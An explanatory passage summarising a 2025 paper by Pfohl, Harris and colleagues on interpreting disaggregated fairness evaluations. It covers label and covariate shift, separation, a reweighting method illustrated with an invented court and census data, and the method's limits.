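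*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines what an auditor should expect under different causal assumptions about six ways in which groups can differ. The most accurate score is guaranteed to satisfy separation in only one of these cases, called *label shift*. In this case, the base rates differ, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group, as with a disease that produces the same symptoms in everyone. Under label shift, any score that ignores group satisfies separation, however inaccurate it is, and adding group to the model generally breaks separation.

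The lender's record of financial trouble fits this pattern. Income fits a different one, *covariate shift*, in which the groups differ in their features but people with the same features have the same risk. The most accurate score is then calibrated within each group and will usually fail separation. A gap in error rates is therefore a sign of a possible problem in a test for a disease that looks the same in everyone, but a good model of how income affects default will usually produce one.

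To help auditors find the reason for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's results with those of the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group in some respect. In the invented court, decisions are wrong for 30% of group a and 18% of group b. The court is wrong about 10% of low-risk defendants and 50% of high-risk ones. Reweighting all defendants to have group a's mix of risks gives an error rate of 30%, and using group b's mix gives 18%, so the distribution of risk explains the whole difference.

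The method was also tested on American census records, with models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Recorded features explained more of the differences between racial groups for income than for insurance. Adding race to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance depending on their race.

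The method can make a bad model look fair. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores group can fit the data very poorly and still show no gap once the auditor has reweighted for the features. A developer who collected too little data on one group could then blame the group's circumstances for the resulting errors. Records that leave people out can also mislead. A court can observe reoffending only among defendants it releases. If its release decisions depended on group, a score that satisfies separation among released defendants may fail it among all defendants. Pfohl and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the records are accurate and representative, and that predicting as well as possible for each group serves fairness, but they warn against taking these assumptions for granted.
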